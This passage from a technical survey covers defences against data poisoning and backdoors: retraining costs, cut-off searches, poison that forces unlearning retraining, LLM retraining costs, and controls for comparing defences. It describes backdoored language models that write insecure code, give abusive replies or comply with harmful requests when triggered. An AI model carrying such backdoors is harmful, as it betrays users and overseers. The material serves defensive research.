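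For a single target, the team replaces the ASR tests in steps 2 to 4 with repeated training. It first retrains on the original data to estimate how often the attack succeeds, and uses that rate to calculate the number of runs, $k$. It accepts the repair only if all $k$ models trained on the cleaned data classify the target correctly, including in new photographs. If models often misclassify similar inputs that nobody attacked, the team compares error rates instead of requiring every model to be correct.

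## What the repetitions cost

Every further round of removal and retraining needs at least one more training run, and often another pass of scoring. Suppose the defender runs $R$ rounds and trains $k$ models with different random seeds in each. If one training run costs $T$, scoring the samples costs $S$ and testing the models costs $E$, the total is

$$R\,(kT + S + E).$$

Eight rounds with three seeds require 24 training runs. If each run takes 50 minutes on one GPU, and scoring and testing take 150 and five minutes per round, the total is $8\,(3\times 50 + 150 + 5)$, or 2,440 minutes, which is about 41 hours. Training and scoring take 20 hours each.

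Most of the extra seeds are unnecessary if the developer trains them only after a model passes, as in the written stopping rule. If the first pass comes in round eight, the developer trains one model in each of the first seven rounds and three in the eighth, for a total of ten instead of 24. The time required falls to about 29 hours, and scoring now makes up more than two thirds of it.

### Measured times

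Goel and colleagues timed the repairs in their image experiments, which they ran on a PC with one GeForce RTX 2080 GPU. The table also shows how many combinations of settings they tried for each result before keeping the best.

| Repair | Average time (minutes) | Share of retraining time | Combinations tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 49.93 | 100% | 1 |
| BadT | 33.19 | 66% | 1 |
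| SCRUB | 16.86 | 34% | 8 |
| Continued training | 10.52 | 21% | 1 |
| SSD | 1.80 | 4% | 50 |

At this speed, 24 retraining runs take 20 hours. One SSD attempt takes 1.8 minutes, but a search of 50 attempts takes 90 minutes, longer than one retraining run. Eight attempts with SCRUB take 135 minutes. A developer could shorten the SSD search by computing the importance of each parameter once and reusing the values. Retraining needs no search because it reuses the settings of the original run.

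Hammoudeh and Lowd timed the scoring step of their loop on one Tesla K80, an older GPU. The table shows how long their influence measure, GAS, took to score the whole training set against one target.

| Attack | One target scored alone (minutes) | Per target, several scored together (minutes) | Targets scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 43 | 8 | 20 |
| Image backdoor | 154 | 25 | 16 |
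| Text poisoning | 462 | 150 | 5 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 404 | 35 | 135 |

Scoring several targets together saves time because they all need the same gradients for the training samples. A developer with only one reported target doesn't get this saving in any round. Newer GPUs are considerably faster. Dividing the training samples among several GPUs also shortens the wait, but the total GPU time stays about the same.

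Finding an unknown target takes far longer than scoring a known one. In the hardest search described earlier, scoring the target and the 450 other images at 35 minutes each would take one K80 about 11 days. For text, Hammoudeh and Lowd shortened the search by first ranking the suspects with very few checkpoints, then scoring only the most suspicious in full. They saw no meaningful loss in performance.

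The time GAS takes to rank the training samples is proportional to the number of checkpoints it uses, so using only the final one makes $S$ much smaller but can worsen the ranking. In the clean-label image attack, it lowered the AUPRC, where 1 is a perfect ranking, from between 0.89 and 0.96 to between 0.60 and 0.84. The fastest measure in the comparison, representer point, took about two minutes on the image backdoor and ranked the samples worst. A poor ranking can outweigh the time saved on scoring if it leads to extra rounds or to the loss of more clean data.

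### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only computation, but the developer also loses clean data. Setting the cut-off to remove more samples per round can reduce the number of retraining runs, but it discards more clean data. Extra rounds are usually worth the money when training takes an hour and data is scarce, while removing more samples per round makes more sense when one run costs millions of dollars and data is plentiful.

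Checkpoints kept for scoring and restarting take up storage space. A model with 32 billion parameters occupies 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 20 checkpoints need about 1.3 TB. Restarting training also requires the optimiser state. For Adam, this is commonly two running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, each taking four bytes per parameter. That adds 384 GB to every checkpoint and brings the total for 20 to about 9 TB.

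Delay matters if people are still using the poisoned model. The developer can train all three seeds at once on three GPUs, but each round can start only after the previous one finishes. In the example, eight rounds still take $8\,(50+150+5)$ minutes, or about 27 hours. Meanwhile the developer can withdraw the model, go back to an older one, or apply a quick repair such as SSD and accept that it may be incomplete.

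Human review also takes time. At ten seconds per image, one person would take more than ten hours to check the roughly 3,760 images that Delta-Influence flagged for the frequency trigger. If the defence has a cap on deletions that triggers a review, its expected total time includes the review time.

### Finding the cut-off in fewer rounds

A developer can also score the samples once and search for the right cut-off along that fixed ranking. This changes the total to

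$$S + R\,(kT + E).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 possible cut-offs, ordered from the one that deletes least to the one that deletes most. Starting at the strict end and moving one step at a time could take 1,000 rounds. The developer can instead start in the middle. If the attack survives deletion at cut-off 500, the right cut-off is among the looser 500; if the attack fails, it is at 500 or stricter. Each test halves the number of candidates, so the search takes at most

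$$\lceil \log_2 1000 \rceil = 10$$

rounds. With three seeds and the times assumed above, it costs 1,700 minutes, or about 28 hours. That is less than the 41 hours for eight rounds with rescoring, even though it includes two more rounds.

The next table compares several searches when cut-off 147 is the strictest one that stops the attack. It assumes one model per test.

| Search | Rounds | Training runs | Cut-off found |
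|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| Ten steps at a time | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| Doubling (1, 2, 4 and so on) | 9 | 9 | 256 |
| Doubling, then halving the last gap | 16 | 16 | 147 |
| Halving | 10 | 10 | 147 |
| Nine cut-offs tested at once | 3 | 27 | 147 |

Doubling the number of samples removed each round is quick but can delete nearly twice as many as necessary. Testing nine cut-offs at once reduces the candidates to a tenth in every round. This takes 2.7 times as many training runs as halving the candidates but finishes in three rounds instead of ten, which may be worth the extra runs while a poisoned model is in use.

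Halving requires only that once one deletion stops the attack, every larger deletion stops it too. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't have to fall steadily as the developer deletes more. In the BadNets experiments of Goel and colleagues, retraining made no difference until the developer had identified about 80% of the poison. Halving can handle this, but a developer who deletes in small steps and looks for gradual improvement might give up long before the ASR drops.

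The assumption can fail for several reasons. In camouflaged poisoning, deleting the samples that mask an attack activates it, so a larger deletion can be worse than a smaller one. With swapped labels, a loose cut-off can remove so many correctly labelled samples that the share of wrong labels rises again. Rescoring between tests also breaks the search, because the ranking changes and a looser cut-off no longer deletes everything a stricter one did.

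Random variation between training runs can also make a test result wrong. A single wrong result makes the search discard the half that contains the boundary, and it never returns to that half. If every test has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). Taking the majority result of three independently trained models raises this to 93% but triples the number of training runs. These figures are pessimistic because most tests are far from the boundary, and those tests are less likely to be wrong. As a check, the developer can train one or two more models at looser cut-offs than the one the search found. If the attack works on any of them, the ranking does not satisfy the assumption.

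### Poison that forces retraining

The other way to save money is to make $T$ smaller. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that retraining may be unnecessary in their loop where a developer can use certified deletion. This is a kind of machine unlearning that mathematically guarantees the updated model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted samples.

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed that attackers can take this saving away. They attacked a method by Guo and colleagues that usually handles a deletion with an approximate update, which is about a thousand times faster than retraining. The method keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error and retrains from scratch when the bound gets too high. Marchant and colleagues designed poisoned samples that raise this bound quickly when the developer deletes them. The table gives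 the average number of deletions the method handled before it had to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary samples | Poisoned samples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Handwritten threes and eights | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Movement data from phones | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

At the rates for threes and eights, 500 separate deletions would trigger about four full retraining runs with ordinary samples and about 55 with poisoned ones. The poison changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so accuracy tests would not reveal it. The attacker did not need the developer's data, because poison made with similar data reduced the interval between full retraining runs on threes and eights to 7.88 deletions, slightly lower than with the real training set.

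The developer can make the model less sensitive to individual samples, at some loss of accuracy. With ten times stronger regularisation, the interval for threes and eights under attack rose from 8.15 to 512 deletions, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. The developer could also limit the damage by collecting many deletion requests and retraining once for all of them.

Marchant and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and no comparable guarantee existed for deep networks when they wrote. Their attack also cannot add computation to a retraining run that the developer was going to do anyway. The attack matters to this procedure because it shows that an average saving in computation measured on ordinary deletions may disappear when the deleted samples come from an attacker.

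### Poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned pretraining data

For a language model, the cost of each round of removal and retraining depends mainly on which stage of training the poison entered. Developers first pretrain a base model on a huge collection of text, then post-train it on much smaller datasets to follow instructions or reason step by step. If only the post-training data contains poison, they can return to the base model and repeat just the post-training. If the pretraining data contains it, they may have to repeat both stages.

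Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has unusually detailed cost figures. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) for the final run of each stage. The next table uses these figures to estimate the cost of the example of 24 training runs. It assumes a price of \$2 per hour for an H100 GPU, the rate that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use for their own estimate in *Olmo 3*.

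| Model and stages repeated | GPU-hours, one run | Cost, one run | GPU-hours, 24 runs | Cost, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, post-training only | 4,169 | \$8,300 | 100,000 | \$0.2 million |
| 32B Instruct, post-training only | 7,128 | \$14,000 | 171,000 | \$0.34 million |
| 32B Think, post-training only | 96,561 | \$193,000 | 2.3 million | \$4.6 million |
| 7B Instruct, everything | 250,682 | \$0.5 million | 6.0 million | \$12 million |
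| 32B Instruct, everything | 1,128,040 | \$2.3 million | 27 million | \$54 million |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Instruct models answer directly, and Think models write out their reasoning first. Repeating all of the training costs about 158 times as much as repeating only the post-training of the 32B Instruct model. Post-training the Think model is expensive mainly because it has to generate many long answers during reinforcement learning.

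The post-training figures exclude an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both versions share. If the poison was in those examples, the developer would have to repeat that stage too. In general, $T$ includes every stage after the last clean checkpoint, even those that used clean data.

The 24 full runs would use more than three times the 8.34 million GPU-hours that the team used for training and experiments for the whole Olmo 3 family. They would also take years. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32B Think model, with 1,024 GPUs reserved for the project. Eight such runs, one after another and with one seed each, would take almost 15 months.

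Another open model has a similar split between stages. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), full training took about 250,000 GPU-hours on older A100 GPUs and cost roughly €500,000. Pretraining took about 235,000 of those hours. It was followed by mid-training on selected data (12,000 hours), training on long documents (2,000) and post-training (about 4,000). If the poison entered after pretraining, repeating the later stages would therefore take at most about 18,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of the total.

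These estimates assume that the old recipe still works on the cleaned data. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up over 91% of the computation in every post-training stage. If deleting samples changed the data so much that the recipe needed the same amount of tuning again, the total for a post-training run would be at least 11 times the figure in the table.

Scoring can also take more computation than training. Computing the influence of every document requires a gradient for each one, which takes about as much computation as one training pass through the data. Language model pretraining typically uses most of the text only once, so scoring with a single checkpoint would take roughly as much computation as pretraining again, and scoring with five would take five times as much. For pretraining data, the developer needs a detector that uses less computation or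 has to limit the scoring to a suspected source.

A large company may be able to afford one repeat but not eight. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs make up 10% to 23% of research and development spending on computing at three major AI companies. Repeating those runs eight times would cost between 80% and 184% of that budget.

### Trial runs on smaller models

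A developer who can afford only one full run can use smaller models to decide what to delete. *LinMix* (2026), which uses small models to choose the mix of data sources for larger ones, gives the cost of its runs on GH200 GPUs. The last column shows each cost multiplied by 24.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | GPU-hours, one run | GPU-hours, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | 5 |
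| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | 41 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | 5,600 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | 41,000 |

Even the 24 runs at 4 billion parameters would use less than 4% of the GPU-hours needed to train the 32B Olmo model once. The GPUs differ, so this comparison is approximate.

Small models predict the effects of ordinary data choices fairly well. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that a change in the training data generally affected predictions in much the same way in a large model and in models up to 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller were poor predictors. By parameter count, a 100-million-parameter model is 320 times smaller than a 32-billion-parameter one, which is close to the ratio that worked poorly, while a 1-billion-parameter model is only 32 times smaller.

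The learning rate matters too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small and larger models to rank datasets by how well models trained on them predicted other text. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when rankings agree completely, stayed above 0.90 as long as the small models used a low learning rate. This held across batch sizes, strengths of weight decay and amounts of training text per parameter.

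Neither result shows that small models can predict whether a backdoor will survive. The dataset rankings measure a model's overall performance, which a backdoor barely changes. The most relevant evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that a simple gibberish backdoor needed a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested. For an attack of that kind, a small model could be a good test of whether too much poison remains.

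More complex attacks may not show up in a small model. Ettinger and colleagues note that small trial models may perform no better than chance on some tasks. If a trigger is supposed to make the model write insecure programs, a model that cannot write working programs will appear safe whatever the data contains. One remedy they suggest is to use substitute measures that respond to smaller differences. A developer could similarly measure how much the trigger raises the probability of the attacker's output, even if the small model never produces that output in full.

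The trial text should include everything that remains from the suspected source and a random sample of the rest, which keeps the number of poisoned documents close to the number in the full dataset. If the whole trial text were sampled at random, most trial models would pass the attack test only because their training data contained no poison. For example, the main pretraining stage of the 32B Olmo model used 5.5 trillion tokens, and a random sample of 3.2 billion tokens is about 0.06% of that. If 250 poisoned documents remained in the full dataset, the sample would contain 0.15 of them on average.

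After the trials, the developer can choose a cut-off that deletes somewhat more text than the small models needed, and train the large model once. Deleting too much text is often cheaper than paying for a second full run. The Olmo team had collected 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, more than it used, so it could have replaced many deleted documents. Specialised sources, such as the scientific papers that supplied most of Olmo 3's long documents, are harder to replace.

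If even one repeat is too expensive, the developer can save the cleaned dataset for their next planned model. Until then, they can repair the current model by continued training, test it again after further fine-tuning, and restrict its use where a surviving backdoor could do the most harm.

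## Comparing another defence with remove-and-retrain

Suppose a researcher's new defence lowers the ASR from 100% to 5%. To show that it improves on removing flagged samples and retraining, the researcher has to run both defences on the same poisoned data with the same training recipe. The comparison also needs controls, because two training runs differ in more than the deleted samples.

### Four controls

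Let $U$ be a random set of training samples of the same size as the flagged set $F$.

| Control | Model | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $A(D)$ | How strong the attack is, and accuracy before any repair |
| Oracle retraining | $A(D \setminus P)$ | The ASR and accuracy that remain when all the poison is gone |
| Retraining after a real detector | $A(D \setminus F)$ | What the procedure achieves when nobody knows $P$ |
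| Retraining after random deletion | $A(D \setminus U)$ | The effect of training again on less data, whichever samples are missing |

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers on datasets cleaned by six detectors. Their results show why the first two controls matter. One BadNets variant on Tiny-ImageNet reached an ASR of only 22.9% with no defence, so a defence that left it at 20% would have achieved almost nothing. Another attack blends a pattern into the whole image and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A model trained on clean data already had an ASR of 69.6% on this attack. Retraining after nearly perfect deletion left an ASR of 63.6%, which would look like failure to a reader who didn't know the clean model's rate.

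Researchers often leave random deletion out of these comparisons. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) deletes the images for which a network's output changes most after denoising. Zhao and Lao tested it on a set of traffic-sign images, of which 148 (about 3%) were poisoned. The fourth column gives the number of poisoned images that a random deletion of the same size would remove on average.

| Data deleted | ASR | Poisoned images deleted | Expected from random deletion | Clean accuracy |
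|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.5% | 0 | 0 | 95.5% |
| 10% | 40.1% | 14 | 15 | 96.5% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 37 | 30 | 93.4% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 59 | 44 | 88.5% |

At 10% the detector did no better than chance, yet the ASR fell by 11 points. At 30% it removed only about 15 more poisoned images than a random choice would have. The detector may have picked the most harmful ones, or this attack may weaken whenever the training set shrinks. The comparison did not include a randomly reduced dataset, so it does not show which explanation is right.

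Random deletion leaves the poisoned share of the data unchanged on average. A detector lowers that share only if its recall exceeds the fraction of the data it deletes:

$$\frac{(1-\text{recall})\,|P|}{|D|-|F|} < \frac{|P|}{|D|} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \text{recall} > \frac{|F|}{|D|}.$$

In one of Zhao and Lao's CIFAR-10 tests, retraining after spectral signatures raised the ASR from 83.0% to 98.0%, although the method had found 52% of the poison. They suggest that deleting too many clean images raised the poisoned share of the whole dataset. But they describe the method as searching only the target class, which contains 10% of the dataset. If so, it deleted 52% of the poison and at most 10% of all images, which would lower the poisoned share of the dataset. The share could still have risen within the target class. Deleting random images from that class alone would test this, so a control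 for a detector that works class by class should randomly delete as many images from each class as the detector did.

### What "retraining" means in a results table

Some papers use "retraining" to mean the oracle, and others use it to mean retraining after removing the samples a detector flagged. The next table shows how much this choice affects the comparison, using results from Hou and colleagues for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. NAD repairs the backdoored model by fine-tuning it under the guidance of a second network.

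| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| Retraining after activation clustering | 82.8% | 64.6% |
| NAD | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Retraining after FLARE | 93.5% | 0.8% |

FLARE found all the poison in this test and flagged no clean images, so the last row is effectively oracle retraining. NAD does worse than that row on both measures, but better than retraining after activation clustering on both. A paper that included only one of these rows, labelled "retraining", could therefore truthfully report that NAD is better or that it is worse, depending on the row.

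*MUBox* uses the word for the oracle, while *Potion* uses it for retraining after deleting a known fraction of the poison and no clean data, which is neither the oracle nor the output of a real detector. A results table should therefore state which samples were deleted.

A model trained on a fully clean dataset also differs from the oracle, because it has clean versions of the images that the attacker altered. The difference can be large. Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, and at that rate a clean-label attack uses all 5,000 images of its target class. Their clean model had an accuracy of 94.2%, but retraining after FLARE deleted the poison gave 84.6%, about what a model that recognises nine of the ten classes would score. The ASR was 0% because the model had no examples of the target class left to learn from.

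### How the attack type changes the result

An attacker using the same trigger can choose the false labels in different ways. In an all-to-one attack, every poisoned image gets the same label. In an all-to-all attack, each gets the label of the next class, so a poisoned image from class 3 is labelled class 4. In an untargeted attack, each gets a random label. Hou and colleagues tested all three with BadNets on CIFAR-10, poisoning 5,000 images. Each cell gives the detector's recall, then the ASR after retraining.

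| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 100% | – / 83.4% | – / 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 99.5% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 64.6% | 0.7% / 92.4% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 0.3% | 20.4% / 62.9% | 7.6% / 92.6% |
| MSPC | 99.1% / 0.6% | 11.7% / 78.2% | 9.4% / 92.1% |
| IBD-PSC | 100% / 0.5% | 7.6% / 62.9% | 7.1% / 91.1% |
| CT | 100% / 0.4% | 4.1% / 61.9% | 0.1% / 90.5% |
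| FLARE | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.8% | 100% / 0.6% |

A researcher who tested only the all-to-one attack would find that six versions of remove-and-retrain work equally well. Against either of the other attacks, five of the six fail, and almost any new defence that works at all would beat those five.

Hou and colleagues attribute the failures to the five detectors' shared assumption that a network learns the trigger more easily than ordinary features. SCALE-UP, MSPC, IBD-PSC and CT, for example, look for images whose predicted label stays the same when the pixels or the network are changed. The network can ignore everything except the trigger in an all-to-one attack, but it must also recognise the original class in an all-to-all attack, where it learned the backdoor more slowly than the ordinary task during the first ten passes through the data. FLARE instead records an extreme activation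 from every channel in all the hidden layers, splits the dataset into two clusters, and flags the one that stays intact over the wider range of densities.

One result in the all-to-all column is also close to a random-deletion control. SCALE-UP deleted 20.4% of the poisoned images and 19.9% of the clean ones, about as random deletion would, but the ASR still fell by 20 points. Activation clustering deleted only two of the 5,000 poisoned images, and the ASR fell by 19 points. A new defence tested on this attack should not be credited with the first 20 points of any reduction in ASR until several undefended training runs show how much the ASR varies.

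High recall was not always necessary. For an untargeted attack that slightly warps the image, FLARE missed about 970 of the 5,000 poisoned images, but retraining still lowered the ASR to 1.8%, below the clean model's 2.5%. An attack that uses random labels may need many more poisoned images to do harm because the labels contradict one another.

### Choosing the cut-off without the answers

An experimenter who knows which samples are poisoned can pick the cut-off with the best recall or the lowest ASR. A new defence may then perform worse than a version of remove-and-retrain that developers couldn't use, because they don't know which samples are poisoned.

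Zhao and Lao's results for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 poisoned images, show the size of the effect.

| Data deleted | Poisoned images left | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 100% | 87.7% |
| 10% | 224 | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| 20% | 107 | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 52 | 1.6% | 85.0% |

An experimenter with the true labels would delete 30% of the samples and report an ASR of 1.6%. Zhao and Lao suggest that developers instead search for a cut-off that keeps accuracy above a chosen level. A developer who accepts a one-point loss of accuracy would stop at 10%, leaving an ASR of 75%, while one who accepts a three-point loss would reach 30%. A new defence with an ASR of 20% on this attack would therefore beat the baseline at the 10% cut-off but not at the 30% cut-off.

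The fair procedure is to choose the cut-off rule using other attacks or datasets, then apply it unchanged. The results table can also show the best cut-off found with the true labels, in a separate row marked as a best case. The new defence's settings must be chosen the same way, because tuning them to the test attack while leaving the baseline at its defaults would bias the comparison in the new defence's favour.

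A detector can be a weak baseline even with a favourable cut-off. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, gave SCALE-UP the threshold with the best detection results, but it still flagged 32% of the BadNets images and 32% of the clean ones, no better than chance. When Hou and colleagues tested it on the same dataset and network with twice as much poison, it flagged 100% of the BadNets images and 19% of the clean ones. Researchers should check that a detector reproduces its published results before using it as a baseline.

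### What to report

For each control and each defence, a reader needs:

- recall, precision and the number of samples deleted, in total and from each class;
- the ASR with its interval, calculated as for the stopping rule, and the numbers of test inputs and training runs behind it;
- clean accuracy, overall and by class;
- the number of rounds, all training runs including those used for tuning, and the total computing time;
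- the cut-off and the stopping rule, and what information the experimenter used to set them.

Many papers give the share $f$ of clean samples flagged instead of precision. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data and $t$ the recall, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\varepsilon t}{\varepsilon t + (1-\varepsilon) f}.$$

In Hou and colleagues' all-to-one test, SCALE-UP had $t = 100\%$ and $f = 19.4\%$, which gives a precision of 36% at their 10% poisoning rate. With the same $t$ and $f$, precision would be 5% if 1% of the data were poisoned.

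Accuracy by class can also help explain a drop in overall accuracy. In the all-to-all BadNets test, activation clustering deleted about 4,500 clean images and accuracy fell by ten points, which is roughly the drop we would expect if it had deleted all the clean images of one class. Deleting 4,500 images at random would probably lower accuracy far less.

### Defences that isolate poison during training

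Some defences remove or suppress poison while the model trains, so they may need fewer full training runs than remove-and-retrain. To account for this, the researcher gives both methods the same total computing time, including scoring and tuning.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, a defence designed for poisoned images that each carry their own barely visible changes. After a warm-up period, EPIC represents each training image by a gradient and picks a fixed number of central images, called medoids, in each class. It assigns every other image to the nearest medoid, drops any medoid with no other image assigned to it, and repeats this every few passes through the data. EPIC relies on the few effective poisoned images having gradients unlike those of their neighbours. In one experiment that trained a model from scratch, the Gradient Matching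 attack (Witches' Brew) needed only 8% of its 500 poisoned images.

Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with hidden triggers, EPIC lowered the ASR from 78.54% to 11.55% and accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%. Yang and colleagues also tested two remove-and-retrain detectors against Gradient Matching. All rows use 200 passes through the data. The number after EPIC is the fraction of the data that it selects as medoids.

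| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 78 |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 202 |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 153 |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.3% | 92.5% | 110 |
| EPIC-0.3 | 0.7% | 87.1% | 88 |

EPIC had a lower ASR than both detectors and took less time, which is good evidence in its favour. However, a faster version of the baseline was possible. The team's 40-pass runs took 15 minutes each, and scoring with spectral signatures added about ten minutes. A developer could train the detector's network for 40 passes, score the images and then train the final model for 200 passes in about 103 minutes in total.

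The comparison also lacks oracle retraining and random deletion. Random deletion is particularly important for judging EPIC, which caught fewer poisoned images than chance would in one of Han and colleagues' tests, though it may have caught the few that mattered to the attack. Training length also has to match, since the attack success rate without a defence was 25% after 40 passes and 45% after 200.

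Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), a method by Chen, Wu and Zhou, starts by treating the 1% of samples with the lowest training loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest as probably clean. It finds the network channels that are most active on the first group compared with the second, scores each sample by its total activity in those channels, and uses the scores to split the dataset into a clean part and an isolated part. It adds the samples judged clean to the clean group and repeats the split, eight times by default. PIPD then trains the model normally on the clean part. For each isolated sample, it pushes the model away from the sample's label for as long as the model still predicts that label.

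With 20% poison, repeating the split cut the ASR for a blended trigger from 98.7% after one split to 50.5% after two and 0.7% after three. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method gave an average ASR of 0.43% and accuracy of 94.5%. Chen, Wu and Zhou compared these results with four other training-time defences, but not with plain retraining without the flagged samples, and they gave no computing times for the comparison. For six of the seven attacks in their detection test, PIPD isolated every poisoned image and no clean ones. Deleting the isolated images and retraining would have been oracle retraining for those six attacks, so one extra run per attack could have shown whether the special training step adds anything.

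HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, finds the poison with a reference model trained to be as backdoored as possible. It first splits the data using an ordinary model's losses, then refines the split in later rounds using the reference model's losses. The loss is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the sample's own label. The cut-off is half the maximum loss, so HARVEY flags any sample with $p$ above one half and needs no list of known poison to set the threshold. It then uses an early reference model to recover clean images from the flagged group, and trains the final model only on the samples judged clean.

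HARVEY is therefore a form of remove-and-retrain with an unusual detector. Its worst ASR in the main results was 1.83%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its recall averaged 99.7% and its precision 66.0%. Against BadNets, it deleted about 4,000 clean images along with 5,000 poisoned ones, and accuracy fell by only half a point. It took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. One pass of training, scoring and retraining would take at least 1.04 hours, so the two methods could easily have been compared at nearly equal running time. The main experiments compare HARVEY with four other training-time defences, but include neither a standard detector followed by retraining nor the oracle.

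### Two recent defences for language models

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, keep every training sample but have a second language model rewrite each one before fine-tuning. The rewriting model is guided by similar texts retrieved from a collection of harmless examples. They tested five backdoors on four chatbot models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting lowered the average ASR from 74.6% to 30.7%, or to 40.2% without the retrieved examples. Rewriting a separate instruction dataset did not lower any model's average score on seven standard benchmarks.

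The method also reduced the effect of poison without a trigger. After fine-tuning on 5,000 samples, 2% of them harmful, the four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. With rewriting, they complied with 26% to 35%. Halloran and Bhatt also give the rates before fine-tuning, which ranged from 2% to 27%. Those rates can't replace an oracle, which would be a model fine-tuned on only the 4,900 harmless samples, because that model might refuse less often than the original.

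Their comparisons include other rewriting methods, a changed training objective and defences that act when the model produces text, but not deletion followed by retraining. In their timing test, the process took 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 4.7 without. Training, scoring and retraining would need two fine-tuning runs, which would take at least 8.8 minutes. A closer baseline would have the second model read each sample and delete the harmful ones instead of rewriting them, which would take about as long as rewriting. Without that baseline, the results do not show whether rewriting is better than deletion.

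In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) have the defender replace 4% of the instruction data with samples that pair four made-up triggers with strings of random words. This creates backdoors that the model is meant to represent in the same way as the attacker's. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean samples, with and without the defensive triggers, and rewards the normal answer over the random words. If the two kinds of backdoor share a representation, removing the defender's also removes the attacker's.

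Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a 52,000-sample dataset so that a trigger made the model give abusive responses. Across four kinds of trigger, the attack success rate fell from 84–96% to at most 0.9% on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), and from 49–88% to at most 0.5% on Qwen3 (8 billion). Each test used 218 prompts, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%.

How much the defence appears to harm the model depends on the control. With the defence, the share of ordinary instructions that Qwen3 answered properly was 1 to 6 percentage points lower than with no defence, but 9 to 14 points lower than for a model trained on clean data. Comparison with the clean model also shows that some attacks are less effective than they appear. A second backdoor makes the model refuse to answer, and one of its triggers rewrites the prompt in a fixed grammatical form. The clean Llama 2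 model, which has no backdoor, already refused 33% of those prompts.

Kim and Lee compared their method with fine-tuning on clean samples, a filter that removes odd words from prompts, and mixing in parameters from a clean model. None of these deletes training samples and retrains. The defender has to insert the defensive triggers before instruction tuning, so a developer who finds the poison afterwards would have to repeat instruction tuning, as with remove-and-retrain. The two methods would then need about the same amount of computation, apart from the detector's scoring and the short final training on 128 samples.
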